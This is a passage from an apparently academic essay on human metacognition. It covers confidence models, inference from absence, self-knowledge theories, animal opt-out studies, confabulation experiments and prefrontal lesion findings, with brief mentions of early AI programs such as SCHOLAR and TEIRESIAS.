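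These keys are not quite what Barr's third premise requires. The same paper argues that people can never recall the keys themselves. The system can match a cue against them but can't read them, so the index is implicit, and only the resulting feeling could be explicit.

### Confidence in a choice

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a similar dispute over whether the confidence people report in a decision comes from the same process that made the decision or from a second-order process that assesses the first.

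Most single-process accounts build on the drift diffusion model. Suppose you are watching a cloud of jittering dots and have to say whether it is drifting left or right. In the model, you keep a running total of the evidence, adding each sample for "right" and subtracting each sample for "left", and you choose when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. The model explains much about people's choices and how long they take, but it appears to predict that everyone is always equally confident, because the total is the same whenever it reaches a given threshold.

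Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, show that the model can be repaired without a second process. One change lets evidence keep accumulating after the choice, and another makes confidence depend on the time taken. If you gather ten units of evidence in one second, the task is probably easier than if it takes you two seconds, so you are more likely to be right. Their experiment favored an account in which confidence reflects the evidence minus a penalty for time, though people did not tune the penalty perfectly to the task. They also argue that two separate accumulators would be wasteful, because the brain would be collecting evidence on the same question twice and could choose better by averaging the two.

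Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw argued for a second-order process in 2017. In their account, one internal signal, *X*act, drives your choice of which way the dots are moving, and a second, *X*conf, informs your confidence in that choice. The signals are related, but each has some noise of its own. Your confidence is the probability that the direction you chose, *a*, matches the true direction, *d*, given both *X*conf and the fact that you chose *a*. Your choice counts as evidence because it carries information about *X*act. If the two signals are identical, the account reduces to a first-order one, and your confidence can't fall below 50% at the moment of choice, because you have just picked the side that the signal indicated. If the signals differ, your confidence can fall below 50%, as when a typist feels that she is hitting the wrong key before she sees the letter on the screen.

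This is richer meta-level processing than reading off a running total. To use her action as evidence, the typist's brain has to contain some model of how her signals produce her actions. Fleming and Daw's mathematics doesn't require that she can consult this model, so the model could still be implicit.

Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026), in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, compared the two types of account using recordings of brain activity. Participants had 1.5 seconds to say which way a cloud of dots was moving. They then had either 0.7 or 3 seconds to rate their certainty on a six-point scale, while the dots stayed on the screen. The researchers fitted models in which confidence came either from continuing the accumulation of evidence that led to the choice or from a separate accumulation.

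Behavior alone couldn't distinguish between the models. But the single-process model was much better at reproducing an electrical signal, recorded at the scalp, that builds up as people accumulate evidence. Several hundred milliseconds before people made their choice, the size of this signal already predicted how confident they would say they were.

eLife's editors considered the evidence solid overall but weaker on this point, because the comparison with the brain signal was qualitative and the study covered only a narrow range of two-stage models. It therefore counts somewhat against a separate process without refuting Fleming and Daw's version. Even the winning model needs an extra step after the evidence has accumulated, in which people convert the total into a rating using a set of cut-offs, with some noise of its own.

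A "don't know" response may come from the same kind of process. In *A dynamic model of deciding not to choose*, Reynolds, Garton and colleagues (2021) propose a race model with several thresholds to explain how often people decline to choose between two options and how long they take to do so. In a model like this, a person can respond to the weakness of the evidence without first forming a belief that it is weak.

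### What children can and cannot report

In the fourth premise, Barr moves from calling the ability to know what one knows "commonplace" to calling it "basic". Something can be commonplace without being basic to cognition; few people would call blushing basic, for example. Evidence from children helps show whether the rest of memory depends on knowing what one knows.

In 1970 Flavell and two colleagues asked children to study a set of items until they were sure they could recall all of them. The older children studied for a while and were usually right when they said they were ready, while the younger ones were usually wrong. In 1977 Ellen Markman gave children in the first three grades instructions for a card game without explaining what the "special card" was. The youngest children often believed they understood, and noticed the gap only when they tried to play.

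Younger children have trouble even with simple questions about what they know. Perner (2011) reports in *Metacognition of Ignorance* that children asked what is inside a box often guess, and that until they are between four and six years old, they cannot say whether they knew or were guessing. Perner considers whether they are unaware of their ignorance or only confused by words such as "know", and cites the behavior of much younger children in support of the second possibility.

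A three-year-old nevertheless remembers a vast number of words, faces and places. Much of human memory works before people can give a good account of what is in it. If explicit meta-knowledge is basic to anything, it must be to something more advanced, such as deliberate study or following instructions that might be incomplete. A simpler kind of monitoring may be present from the start, but if so, the children's failures suggest that it is largely implicit.

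Nelson and Narens point out that people act on their self-monitoring, which is a better argument for its importance than how common it is. Adults use the feeling of knowing to decide how long to search their memories, and Reder and Ritter's participants used it to choose between retrieving an answer and calculating it.

### Meta-level knowledge without a directory

Barr's third premise is that memory *includes* knowledge about its own contents, but the experiments suggest that people work out such knowledge when they need it. The result is still self-knowledge, just as your pulse is a fact about you even if you had no record of it before you counted. Similarly, a person who infers from a few remembered letters that she will recognize a name has reached a conclusion about her own memory.

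That makes the conclusion meta-level, whatever it is based on. *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling*, a philosophical paper, similarly classifies feelings by what they are about. It groups the feeling of knowing with feelings about what one's cognitive system can produce, as opposed to feelings about what it has already produced. The cues need not be about the mind. The letters F and K are just letters, and treating their arrival as a sign that the rest is in memory takes a further step.

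Whether the conclusion is also explicit varies from case to case. Koriat's students gave numerical estimates of their chances, and someone who feels that she knows a name can tell a friend so, decide to wait for it to come to her, or discount the feeling on learning that the question was a trick. In doing so, she uses or revises a representation of her own knowledge. The split-second choice between retrieving an answer and calculating it may not require such a representation, because a habit of trying memory first whenever a problem looks familiar would produce the same behavior. This could also be true when someone is asked for Paul Newman's phone number. The question brings back his films but nothing about a telephone, and a person who answers "I don't know it" may only be reporting that no number came to mind.

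Barr's explanatory claim therefore survives in a weaker form. People do use knowledge of their own memories, but they seem to infer most of it on the spot, and they mostly can't access the rules they use to infer it. The closest parallel among the machines is the Wordle player that Laird and colleagues described, which detected that a word was familiar and reasoned about why. TEIRESIAS, which stored descriptions of its own rules, is a poorer model of a person with a name on the tip of the tongue. It may be a better model of people who rely on settled beliefs about their memories, for instance when they conclude that something never happened because they would have remembered it.

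## Concluding something from the fact that one does not know or see it

*Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) asks whether Moldavia is one of the United States. Most adult Americans can say that it isn't, even if they don't know where it is and couldn't name all fifty states. They have heard the states' names often enough to recognize each one, so if Moldavia were a state, they would recognize its name as one. The same people can't rule out a small American town called Moldavia, because they wouldn't expect to have heard of it.

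This is a lack-of-knowledge inference. In the feeling-of-knowing experiments, people drew conclusions about their own memories. Here, a belief about one's memory is a premise for a conclusion about American geography. If people often reason this way, many of their ordinary beliefs about the world depend on meta-knowledge, which is why this inference best supports Barr's explanatory claim.

In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe a man who was certain he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. "It's not something that one would forget," he said. Gentner and Collins expected such inferences to be stronger for important facts, and for people who know a lot about the subject. To test this, they had 14 students rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, your niece remembers seeing an oriole and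 a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten. Some versions described her as knowing a lot about birds, and others as a five-year-old who knew very little. Some replaced the robin with a wren, which is less memorable. For comparison, the students also rated how likely someone who had seen an oriole and a starling was to have seen a robin or a wren, without being told what the person remembered.

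Across ten such stories, the average rating was 1.26 without information about memory and −0.78 when the character didn't remember the event. Among characters who didn't remember, the average was −1.46 for experts and −0.10 for novices. Not remembering also lowered ratings more for important items (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for less important ones (from 0.12 to −0.59).

The students were judging other people's memories, though, which is object-level knowledge. Gentner and Collins chose this method because it is hard to manipulate what people know about themselves. In a second experiment, they tested the idea that people might judge their own expertise by noticing how many similar things they can recall. If so, failing to remember a robin should count for more when the niece can recall five other birds than when she can recall two, but it counted for less. The students clearly accepted the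 principle, but the experiments don't explain how people apply it to themselves.

### How much a failure to detect something proves

Suppose you are looking for something that may or may not be there. Let *p*(*T*) be the chance, before you look, that it is present, and let *p*(*e*|*T*) be your chance of detecting it if it is. Assume that you never have false alarms. Then you will detect it with probability *p*(*e*|*T*)*p*(*T*), and in all other cases you will detect nothing. Those cases include every case in which the thing is absent, which have a total probability of 1 − *p*(*T*). So if you detect nothing, the probability that the thing is absent is

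(1 − *p*(*T*)) / (1 − *p*(*e*|*T*)*p*(*T*)).

If *p*(*T*) is 0.5 and you detect such things half the time, this is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If you detect them 90% of the time, it is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If you could never detect them, it stays at 0.5 and you have learned nothing by looking. Two people can therefore see the same things on the same shelf and rightly draw different conclusions, because they have different beliefs about their own eyesight.

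Mazor (2025), in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of shopping for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. You can't smell any, so you suspect that the shop has none, but then you wonder whether your nose is working. You sniff a mandarin and can smell it, so you become confident that there are no durians. Smelling the mandarin raised your estimate of *p*(*e*|*T*), the probability that you would smell durians if the shop had them, without giving you any information about the shop's stock.

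The formula applies to any source of information, including external ones. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press (2025) point out that if Taylor Swift's Wikipedia page doesn't mention that she has retired from music, she almost certainly hasn't. The same omission from the cellist Natalia Gutman's page is much weaker evidence, because editors update it irregularly. Both inferences rely on beliefs about Wikipedia, which are object-level. Such an inference involves meta-knowledge only when the source is one's own memory or senses.

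### Databases and the closed-world assumption

Many databases make the closed-world assumption that a statement is false if the program can't find it in its records or derive it from them. In the formula, this means fixing *p*(*e*|*T*) at 1. Collins and colleagues give the example of a complete catalogue of moon rocks. If it lists no basaltic rocks, "no" is the right answer to whether astronauts brought any back. A geography database that happened to list no American volcanoes would also return "no" when asked whether there are any, and it would be wrong. A program of this kind makes the lack-of-knowledge inference without representing how complete its knowledge is, so the programmer has to know that.

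Collins and colleagues gave some of the missing information to SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue with the student. They marked the few lists that were complete, such as the countries on Argentina's northern border. For other questions, SCHOLAR compared how much it had stored on different subjects. If a student asked whether Guyana produces rubber, it compared the depth of its information about Guyana's agricultural products with the importance of rubber in its entries for Peru and Colombia. The more it had on Guyana, the more confidently it answered "no". This is explicit meta-knowledge, since the program used it to answer.

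Human reasoning is sometimes closer to the case of the moon rock catalogue. When someone asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, one person replied that it is in Pennsylvania. This rules out New Jersey only if there is just one Philadelphia, and there is another in Mississippi. Collins and colleagues think that when people find a single answer in memory, they assume by default that it is the only one. They describe this assumption as implicit, built into the way people reason. So people can confidently answer "no" without estimating how much they know.

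### Why Mazor thinks people need a self-model

Mazor argues that perception depends on the same kind of inference. When you say you can see that there is no glass of water on your desk, on his account you are inferring this from not seeing a glass and from believing that you would have seen one if it were there. This belief is about a hypothetical situation you may never have been in, so a list of facts about your past performance wouldn't be enough to support it. You need a self-model that can make predictions about new cases. Mazor thinks this model is simplified and partly unavailable to introspection, as a native speaker's knowledge of grammar is.

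The alternative is to detect absences directly. In a model that Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen proposed in 2001, the brain decides whether a dim light is on by comparing neurons that respond to light with neurons that respond to its absence. The more active group determines the answer, and the brain needs no beliefs about how sensitive either group is. Mazor objects that this works only if the two groups mirror each other, which is plausible for a choice between leftward and rightward motion but not for the presence or absence of an object. Neurons for the absence of cats would fire almost constantly, as would neurons for the absence of zebra stripes. The resources required grow very quickly if the brain must also represent absent combinations of features. A hundred yes-or-no features have about 10³⁰ combinations, and all but one of them are absent at any moment. Representing what is present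 and inferring the rest takes far fewer resources.

People usually find absence harder to judge than presence, as we would expect if they infer it from not seeing something. In experiments with faint images, people take longer to decide that nothing is there than that something is, and they are less confident even when they are right. The difference in confidence shrinks or reverses when experimenters make an image hard to notice by occupying people's attention. One explanation is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed, but not when a signal was too weak for their eyes.

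Visual search offers a more specific test. An orange shape stands out immediately among red and green ones, however many of those there are. When there is no orange shape, nothing stands out, yet people still say "absent" immediately, as if they knew that an orange shape would have stood out. A backward N also stands out among normal Ns, but when there isn't one, people check the letters one by one before saying "absent". Mazor takes this to be a blind spot in their self-model, which doesn't capture that a backward N would have stood out.

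In memory experiments, people are better at recognizing their own name when it was on a list, and more confident that it wasn't there when it was absent. In 2005, Strack, Förster and Werth led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others to believe the opposite. In a later test, people who thought common words were memorable were more likely to say that a common word hadn't been on the list. Presumably they reasoned that they would have remembered it.

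### Detecting a letter behind bars

Mazor, Moran and Press tested the role of such beliefs in vision in three online experiments with about 250 people each. Participants had to say whether a letter was hidden in flickering noise. Black pixels or bars covered part of the display, and the amount covered varied between trials.

The researchers compared people with an ideal observer that has a sensor for the letter's presence but none for its absence. In their example, the sensor has a 20% chance of firing at each moment if the letter is there and a 5% chance if it isn't, so a firing is four times as likely if the letter is present. But a moment without firing is only about 1.2 times (0.95/0.80) as likely if the letter is absent, so it takes about eight such moments to cancel out one firing. This explains why decisions about absence are slower and less confident.

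Now suppose the bars halve both rates, to 10% and 2.5%. A firing still favors presence by four to one, but a moment without firing favors absence by only 1.08 to one. When more of the display is covered, an observer who takes this into account will say "absent" more slowly and less confidently, and will have more false alarms. One who ignores it will say "absent" sooner and have fewer false alarms, because the sensor fires less.

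On average, people took the bars into account in some ways but not others. When the bars covered more, people were less confident that the letter was absent, and in two of the three experiments they had more false alarms. The effect on false alarms was larger in the experiment that also showed two examples of the letter behind the same bars, so that people could see how much the bars hid. But the bars did not change how long people took, on average, to decide that the letter was absent.

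This average hid differences between individuals. The researchers tested 20 people for hundreds of trials each. The bars made four of them significantly slower to say "absent" and four significantly faster. For four people, the best-fitting model was an observer with accurate beliefs about the bars, and for nine it was an observer whose beliefs could be wrong. For one it was an observer with a separate sensor for absence, and for six it was an observer who ignored the bars. These six may have been reporting whether they saw the letter rather than whether it was there. The results support Mazor's account for many people, but they don't show that everyone uses a self-model in such a simple task.

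### Whether a habit would do as well

One objection is that a learned threshold could produce the same results. People might stop searching after a certain time and adjust that time when they make mistakes. They do become slower to say "absent" after missing a target. Such a threshold could become very accurate and still be as implicit as the two-degree range in McCarthy's thermostat.

Mazor accepts that people adjust their thresholds in this way, but asks how they set them before they have made any mistakes. He and Stephen Fleming looked at the first trial of a search experiment, in which the target was always absent. People looking for a red dot among blue dots, an easy search, gave up quickly however many dots there were. People looking for a red dot among blue dots and red squares, a harder search, took longer when there were more items. So people must have had some idea of how hard each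 search would be before they began.

This rules out a threshold learned during the experiment, but people have been looking for things all their lives and could have arrived with good habits. The same problem affects an experiment in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility* (Schipper and Mazor, 2025). Small letters in the display were easier to detect than large ones, but more people believed the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, people were more confident that a letter was present when it was small (0.83 against 0.80), but more confident that a letter was absent when it would have been large (0.78 against 0.76). So their confidence in absence followed their mistaken belief and not what they could actually see. These differences are small, and only the one for absence reappeared in a second experiment. The ideal-observer model wrongly predicted that people would be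 more confident of the absence of small letters. Since large things usually are easier to see, a habit from everyday life could produce the same mistake.

Another objection, from the philosopher Anna Farennikova, is that people simply perceive absence. You leave your laptop on a café table, and when you return you see at once that it has gone. Farennikova thinks you experience a mismatch between what you see and what you expected. Mazor replies that if you weren't wearing your glasses, you could experience the same mismatch without concluding that the laptop had gone. You would have to adjust your expectation to how well you could see, which requires knowledge of your own eyesight. This reply seems right but incomplete to me, because a visual system could make such adjustments automatically.

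Strack and colleagues' result is harder to explain as a habit. They changed people's judgments within a single session by changing what those people believed about their memories, so the people were using a representation that could be revised. The shopper who sniffs a mandarin is an even clearer case, because she doubts her sense of smell, tests it and can explain her reasoning to a friend. Mazor regards such explicit reasoning as the exception. What people say about their memory can even conflict with how they use it. They tend to say that common words are more memorable than rare ones, but they are better at rejecting rare words that weren't on a list, as if they knew rare words are more memorable. The explanatory claim is therefore well supported for deliberate reasoning about what one would have noticed or remembered, but the knowledge behind quick perceptual judgments may be only implicit.

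### Pretending not to know

Habit is least likely to help with a task people have rarely practiced. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026), 1,001 adults played either Battleship, in which players find hidden ships by guessing squares on a grid, or Hangman, in which they guess a word letter by letter. Everyone played some games normally. In other games, they could see the solution throughout and earned a bonus for playing as if they couldn't.

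Players were good at pretending not to know the answer. Apart from 20 people who went straight to the ships, Battleship players took an average of 16.1 guesses when pretending and 15.9 when playing normally. Hangman players made about one extra wrong guess when pretending, but they made more wrong guesses for the words that really were harder. Pretenders also copied the logic of the game. After hitting both squares of a two-square boat in Battleship, normal players often tried a neighboring square in case they had found part of the three-square submarine. They did this 52% of the time if the submarine was still hidden and 4% if they had already sunk it. For pretenders, who knew where everything was, the figures were 22% and 4%.

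Their pretense was imperfect. In Battleship, they exaggerated the pauses that normal players made, and fewer of their games were unusually lucky or unlucky. The clearest failure came when Hangman players had to continue from "_A_A_A", with the clue that the word was a fruit. Of those who really didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, the missing letters of "banana". So did 78% of pretenders who knew that the answer was "banana", but only 29% of those who knew that it was "papaya". Many in the papaya group avoided P, so they realized that they shouldn't get the answer too easily, but they failed to predict that they would have thought of bananas if they hadn't known the answer.

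Other participants who watched replays could not tell who was pretending. They were right 51% of the time, whereas a simple statistical classifier was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman.

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips conclude that players ran a simplified model of their own minds. The researchers can't completely rule out that players put the solution out of mind and then played normally. But the solution stayed on the screen, and imperfect suppression wouldn't explain why the games were so alike. It is less clear that the players were modelling themselves. They were trying to match the play of people without hints, and could have imagined a typical player, which would also explain why their games were too uniform. In that case they were applying to themselves what they knew about people in general.

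## Whether self-knowledge is a separate faculty or ordinary reasoning about oneself

If the Battleship and Hangman players were applying to themselves what they knew about people in general, they needed no special access to their own minds. Some philosophers think most self-knowledge works like this, while others think people have a mechanism for detecting their own mental states. The dispute affects what Barr could mean by treating knowledge of what one knows as a basic property of human cognition.

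A basic ability might be pervasive (it turns up in most people and most kinds of thinking), built in (the mind has machinery specifically for it), or indispensable (people could not think well without it). An ability can be basic in one sense and not in the others. Reading is pervasive among adults in literate countries, but humans did not evolve machinery for it, and people were intelligent long before anyone could read. Color vision is built in, but color-blind people think as well as anyone else.

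### Four accounts of how people know their own minds

The philosopher David Armstrong compared introspection to perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes his account as one in which the brain runs a "self-scanning process" that takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism of this kind in 2003. It takes the content of a belief, such as "it is raining", and produces a second belief, "I believe it is raining". The person makes no inference and need not know that the mechanism exists. If this account, known as inner sense, is correct, self-knowledge comes from a built-in mechanism.

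If people knew their own beliefs through a separate faculty, an "inner sense", that faculty could fail. Sydney Shoemaker objected that a rational person could then be "self-blind", with beliefs but no ability to recognize them, and he thought this impossible for anyone who understands what a belief is. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature can know its own beliefs, it might do so by inner sense. Shoemaker's argument covers only creatures that have the concept of belief, so it doesn't show that creatures without the concept need self-knowledge to think.

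Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 and 2011 that people detect their own mental states with the same "mindreading" system they use to detect other people's, not with an inner scanner. He argued that this system evolved for dealing with other people and that it works by interpreting sensory evidence. In your own case, the evidence includes mental images and inner speech, which nobody else can observe. Krista Lawlor, who holds a similar view, gives the example of Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her mind. She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want another child.

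On this account, people have built-in machinery for understanding one another, and self-knowledge is a by-product of it. Laird and colleagues similarly explained metacognition in machines without extra modules. Koriat's results also fit this account, since his students seemed to infer what they knew from whatever came to mind. Critics reply that people don't usually have to infer their own opinions. Richard Moran argues that someone who did would be alienated from those opinions.

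If people use one system to understand both their own minds and other people's, damage to it should affect both abilities. Nichols and Stich argued that autistic people have trouble understanding other minds but not their own, and that some symptoms of schizophrenia show the reverse. Carruthers disputes the evidence in both cases.

Gareth Evans noticed that people often find out what they believe without considering their minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule of inference: from *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*". When you apply the rule to yourself, the conclusion is always true, because you can infer something from a premise only if you believe the premise. The rule doesn't work for people in general, since rain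 in Osaka is no evidence that anyone in particular believes it is raining there. Anyone who can think about the weather and has the concept of belief can use the rule, without scanning their own mind or interpreting evidence about themselves.

You can't reliably use Byrne's rule to find out what you believed a minute ago, because thinking about world politics, for example, may give you an opinion you didn't have before you were asked. Critics also doubt that the rule works for beliefs people hold with less than complete confidence. It helps even less with Barr's examples, because you can't start from a premise about Paul Newman's phone number if you have no idea what the number is.

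Joëlle Proust's account suits those examples better. She argues that people can monitor their thinking through feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence, without using concepts such as "belief" or "memory". *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) calls this procedural metacognition. In declarative metacognition, by contrast, people attribute mental states to themselves. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, you might keep trying to recall it because of the feeling alone, without ever thinking that you know it.

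These accounts don't all compete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they often aim to explain different things, and people may have several ways of knowing their own minds. Byrne's rule is plausible for opinions, Carruthers's interpretation for motives, and Proust's feelings for memory. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) have to choose among similar accounts before they can say what would count as introspection in an AI model.

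### Animals that opt out and place bets

If monitoring by feeling needs no concepts of mental states, animals may be able to do it. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, Stephen Fleming describes an early test. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to swim to one lever when he heard a low sound and to another when he heard a high one, and Natua got a fish for each correct answer. Some sounds were hard to classify. Smith then added a third lever that gave Natua an easier trial. Natua learned to press it only on difficult trials, and was more likely to do so the longer he had hesitated between the other two.

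In a more natural test, an ape has to find food in one of several opaque tubes and can bend down to look inside before choosing. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often if they did not see where the food went. When looking takes more effort, apes make far fewer unnecessary checks but still look when they need to. This is evidence against the idea that they simply search until they see food. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their thinking. The evidence on capuchin monkeys is mixed.

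Carruthers thinks the animals may only be responding to risk, anxiety or curiosity. Natua might press the third lever because hard sounds make him anxious, and an anxious animal need not represent that it is anxious or doesn't know the answer. The psychologist Josef Perner similarly distinguishes between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. This objection is hard to answer from behavior alone, because a representation of uncertainty and a direct response to uncertainty could lead an animal to press the same lever. So although monitoring seems to be widespread, even beyond our own species, much of it may be implicit.

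### Reasons that people make up

People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen their pair for its quality. When the researchers asked whether its position could have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

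Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe another study that Nisbett and Wilson used. Everyone took a dummy pill before receiving electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters told one group that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are effects of the shocks. They told another group to expect numb feet, itching and a slight headache. The group that could blame the pill for its symptoms took four times as much shock on average. Yet only 3 of the 12 people interviewed from that group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical explanation for taking so much shock was that the person had built radios as a teenager and perhaps got used to shocks.

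This comparison shows that the story about the pill affected how much shock the group took, but not why any one person took more. Someone who really had got used to shocks may therefore have been partly right.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness in 2005. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% if we include people who later said they had suspected something. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing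 any.

The standard reply is that such experiments test whether people know the causes of their choices, and that people may still know what they are currently thinking. The shopper knew which stockings she preferred and was wrong only about why. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can know what they are attending to or intending. In 2002, Wilson further conceded that when a conscious thought causes a response, people have privileged access to that cause.

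This reply works well for the stockings but is less convincing for the pill, because most of the people interviewed didn't report having had the thought that supposedly influenced them. Either they forgot it or it was never conscious. In the choice-blindness experiment, people lost track of both what they had chosen a few seconds earlier and why. But neither result shows that people are often wrong about a thought while they are having it.

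On reasons, then, Carruthers has the stronger argument. People seem to explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by finding a plausible reason. The swapped photographs also show how Evans's method can go wrong. Someone who looks at a face and says what is attractive about it may describe their present opinion correctly, but this is a poor way to find out why they earlier chose a different face. In five surveys, Kozuch and Nichols found that people don't assume they can observe everything in their minds, but do overestimate their access, particularly to their decisions.

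### What brain damage can separate

If self-monitoring has its own machinery, brain damage should sometimes impair it and spare the thinking it monitors. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven people who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex through surgery for tumors or epilepsy with eleven patients with temporal lobe damage and nineteen healthy people. In one task, participants saw two circles full of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone scored about the same. In a second task, participants studied 50 words, then picked out the studied word from each of a series of pairs and again rated their confidence.

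The researchers measured each person's self-monitoring with the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′. Here *d*′ measures how well the person tells the two options apart, and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means their confidence is as informative as it could be, given how well they do the task.

On the dots, the prefrontal patients were right 65.9% of the time and the healthy group 64.6%, and the two groups were about equally confident overall. But the prefrontal patients were much worse at telling which of their answers were right, with an average ratio of 0.46, against 0.88 for the healthy group and 0.84 for the temporal-lobe patients. On the words, the prefrontal patients' ratio was 1.04 and the healthy group's was 1.09, so the prefrontal patients' monitoring of memory seemed to be intact.

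Seven patients is a small group, and their damage extended into other prefrontal areas. Fleming and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring perception may be harder than monitoring memory. If so, damage to a single system could affect only the harder task. To rule that out, they would need other patients who have trouble monitoring memory but not perception.

Experiments on monkeys come closer to that standard, but only for memory. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues showed two macaques a series of four pictures, then tested whether they recognized a picture from the series. After each answer, the monkey bet on whether it was right. According to the University of Tokyo's *Macaque brains judge confidence of own memory* (2017), a high bet earned a large reward only if the answer was right, while a low bet earned a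 small reward either way. Brain scans found one prefrontal site that was active when the monkeys bet high on the first three pictures, and another that was active when they bet high on the last.

The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing the first site made the monkeys bet less accurately on the earlier pictures, and silencing the second made them bet less accurately on the last one. Neither made them worse at recognizing the pictures, and injections of salt water had no effect. Since each site affected a different set of bets, the result can't be due to one kind of bet being harder.

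*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reported a similar pattern for memory of locations. Three macaques with damage near the first of those sites remembered locations normally, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy when the locations were close together. This is weaker evidence because these monkeys placed no bets. The researchers instead treated fast answers as confident ones, but in the betting experiment, how quickly the monkeys answered did not predict how they bet. Kwok and colleagues also cite a finding that a third site, at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, supports monkeys' awareness that they have not seen a picture before. This finding bears directly on Barr's question about ignorance.

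These results make it likely that some of the machinery for monitoring is separate from the machinery for remembering and seeing, but they don't show that the prefrontal cortex is Armstrong's scanner. Fleming and colleagues suggest that this region may represent confidence explicitly, or may keep people's standards for rating their confidence steady. Even the single-process model that Grogan and colleagues favored had a final step in which people use cut-offs to turn evidence into a rating. If damage made those cut-offs drift, people would choose as well as before but their ratings would become less informative, even though they had lost no faculty for observing mental states.

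The monkeys had separate sites for different memories, and the patients could no longer monitor their perception but could still monitor their memory, which suggests several monitors rather than one. But people who monitor themselves well in one task tend to do so in others. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) compares four tasks covering memory, vision and executive function, and reports this correlation for five of the six pairs. Specialized monitors may share some machinery.

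Separate machinery need not be innate, either. A stroke can leave someone able to speak and write but not read, even though reading is learned. A brain could similarly develop separate circuits for confidence through years of practice.

The damage gives clearer, though limited, evidence about whether self-monitoring is indispensable. The patients judged dots as well as healthy people did, so whatever they had lost was not necessary for judging dots. But the experiment didn't let them use their confidence to improve, for example by asking for a second look or skipping a hard trial, so any harm from the loss might not have shown. Fleming and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease or addiction who are less aware of their problems engage less with treatment and are worse at taking their medication. The patients' loss was also only partial,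 and nobody has yet removed all of a person's self-monitoring while leaving the rest of their intelligence in place.

### How far self-monitoring goes with intelligence

Two studies found little or no connection between people's scores on intelligence tests and how well they monitor themselves. Filippi, Ceccolini and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function*, gave a similar dot task to 330 people aged 7 to 80 and measured monitoring with the same kind of ratio. It was almost unrelated to scores on a standard test of non-verbal reasoning, memory for digits or a planning puzzle. Executive function was best in young adults and declined steeply in old age, while self-monitoring was best in middle age and stayed high afterwards. Among Fleming's participants, people with higher IQs remembered more words but were no better at judging which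 of their answers were right.

These near-zero correlations arise partly because the ratio removes differences in how well people do the task. Suppose two people both have a ratio of 0.8, but one has a *d*′ of 1 and the other a *d*′ of 2. Their meta-*d*′ values are 0.8 and 1.6, so the more able person's confidence is a much better guide to when they are right. Intelligence doesn't seem to be correlated with the efficiency of self-monitoring, meaning how good it is once we allow for skill at the task.

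In school, too, children's estimates of their own performance are only weakly related to how well they do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*, had 3,946 Chinese sixth-graders take verbal and mathematics tests and then estimate their scores. Estimated and actual scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.23. In the researchers' model, a typical girl scored about 50% but thought she had scored about 71%. Boys were even more confident, and children who believed in their academic ability gave higher estimates than their results alone would predict. These were school tests rather than intelligence tests, so they bear on intelligence only indirectly.

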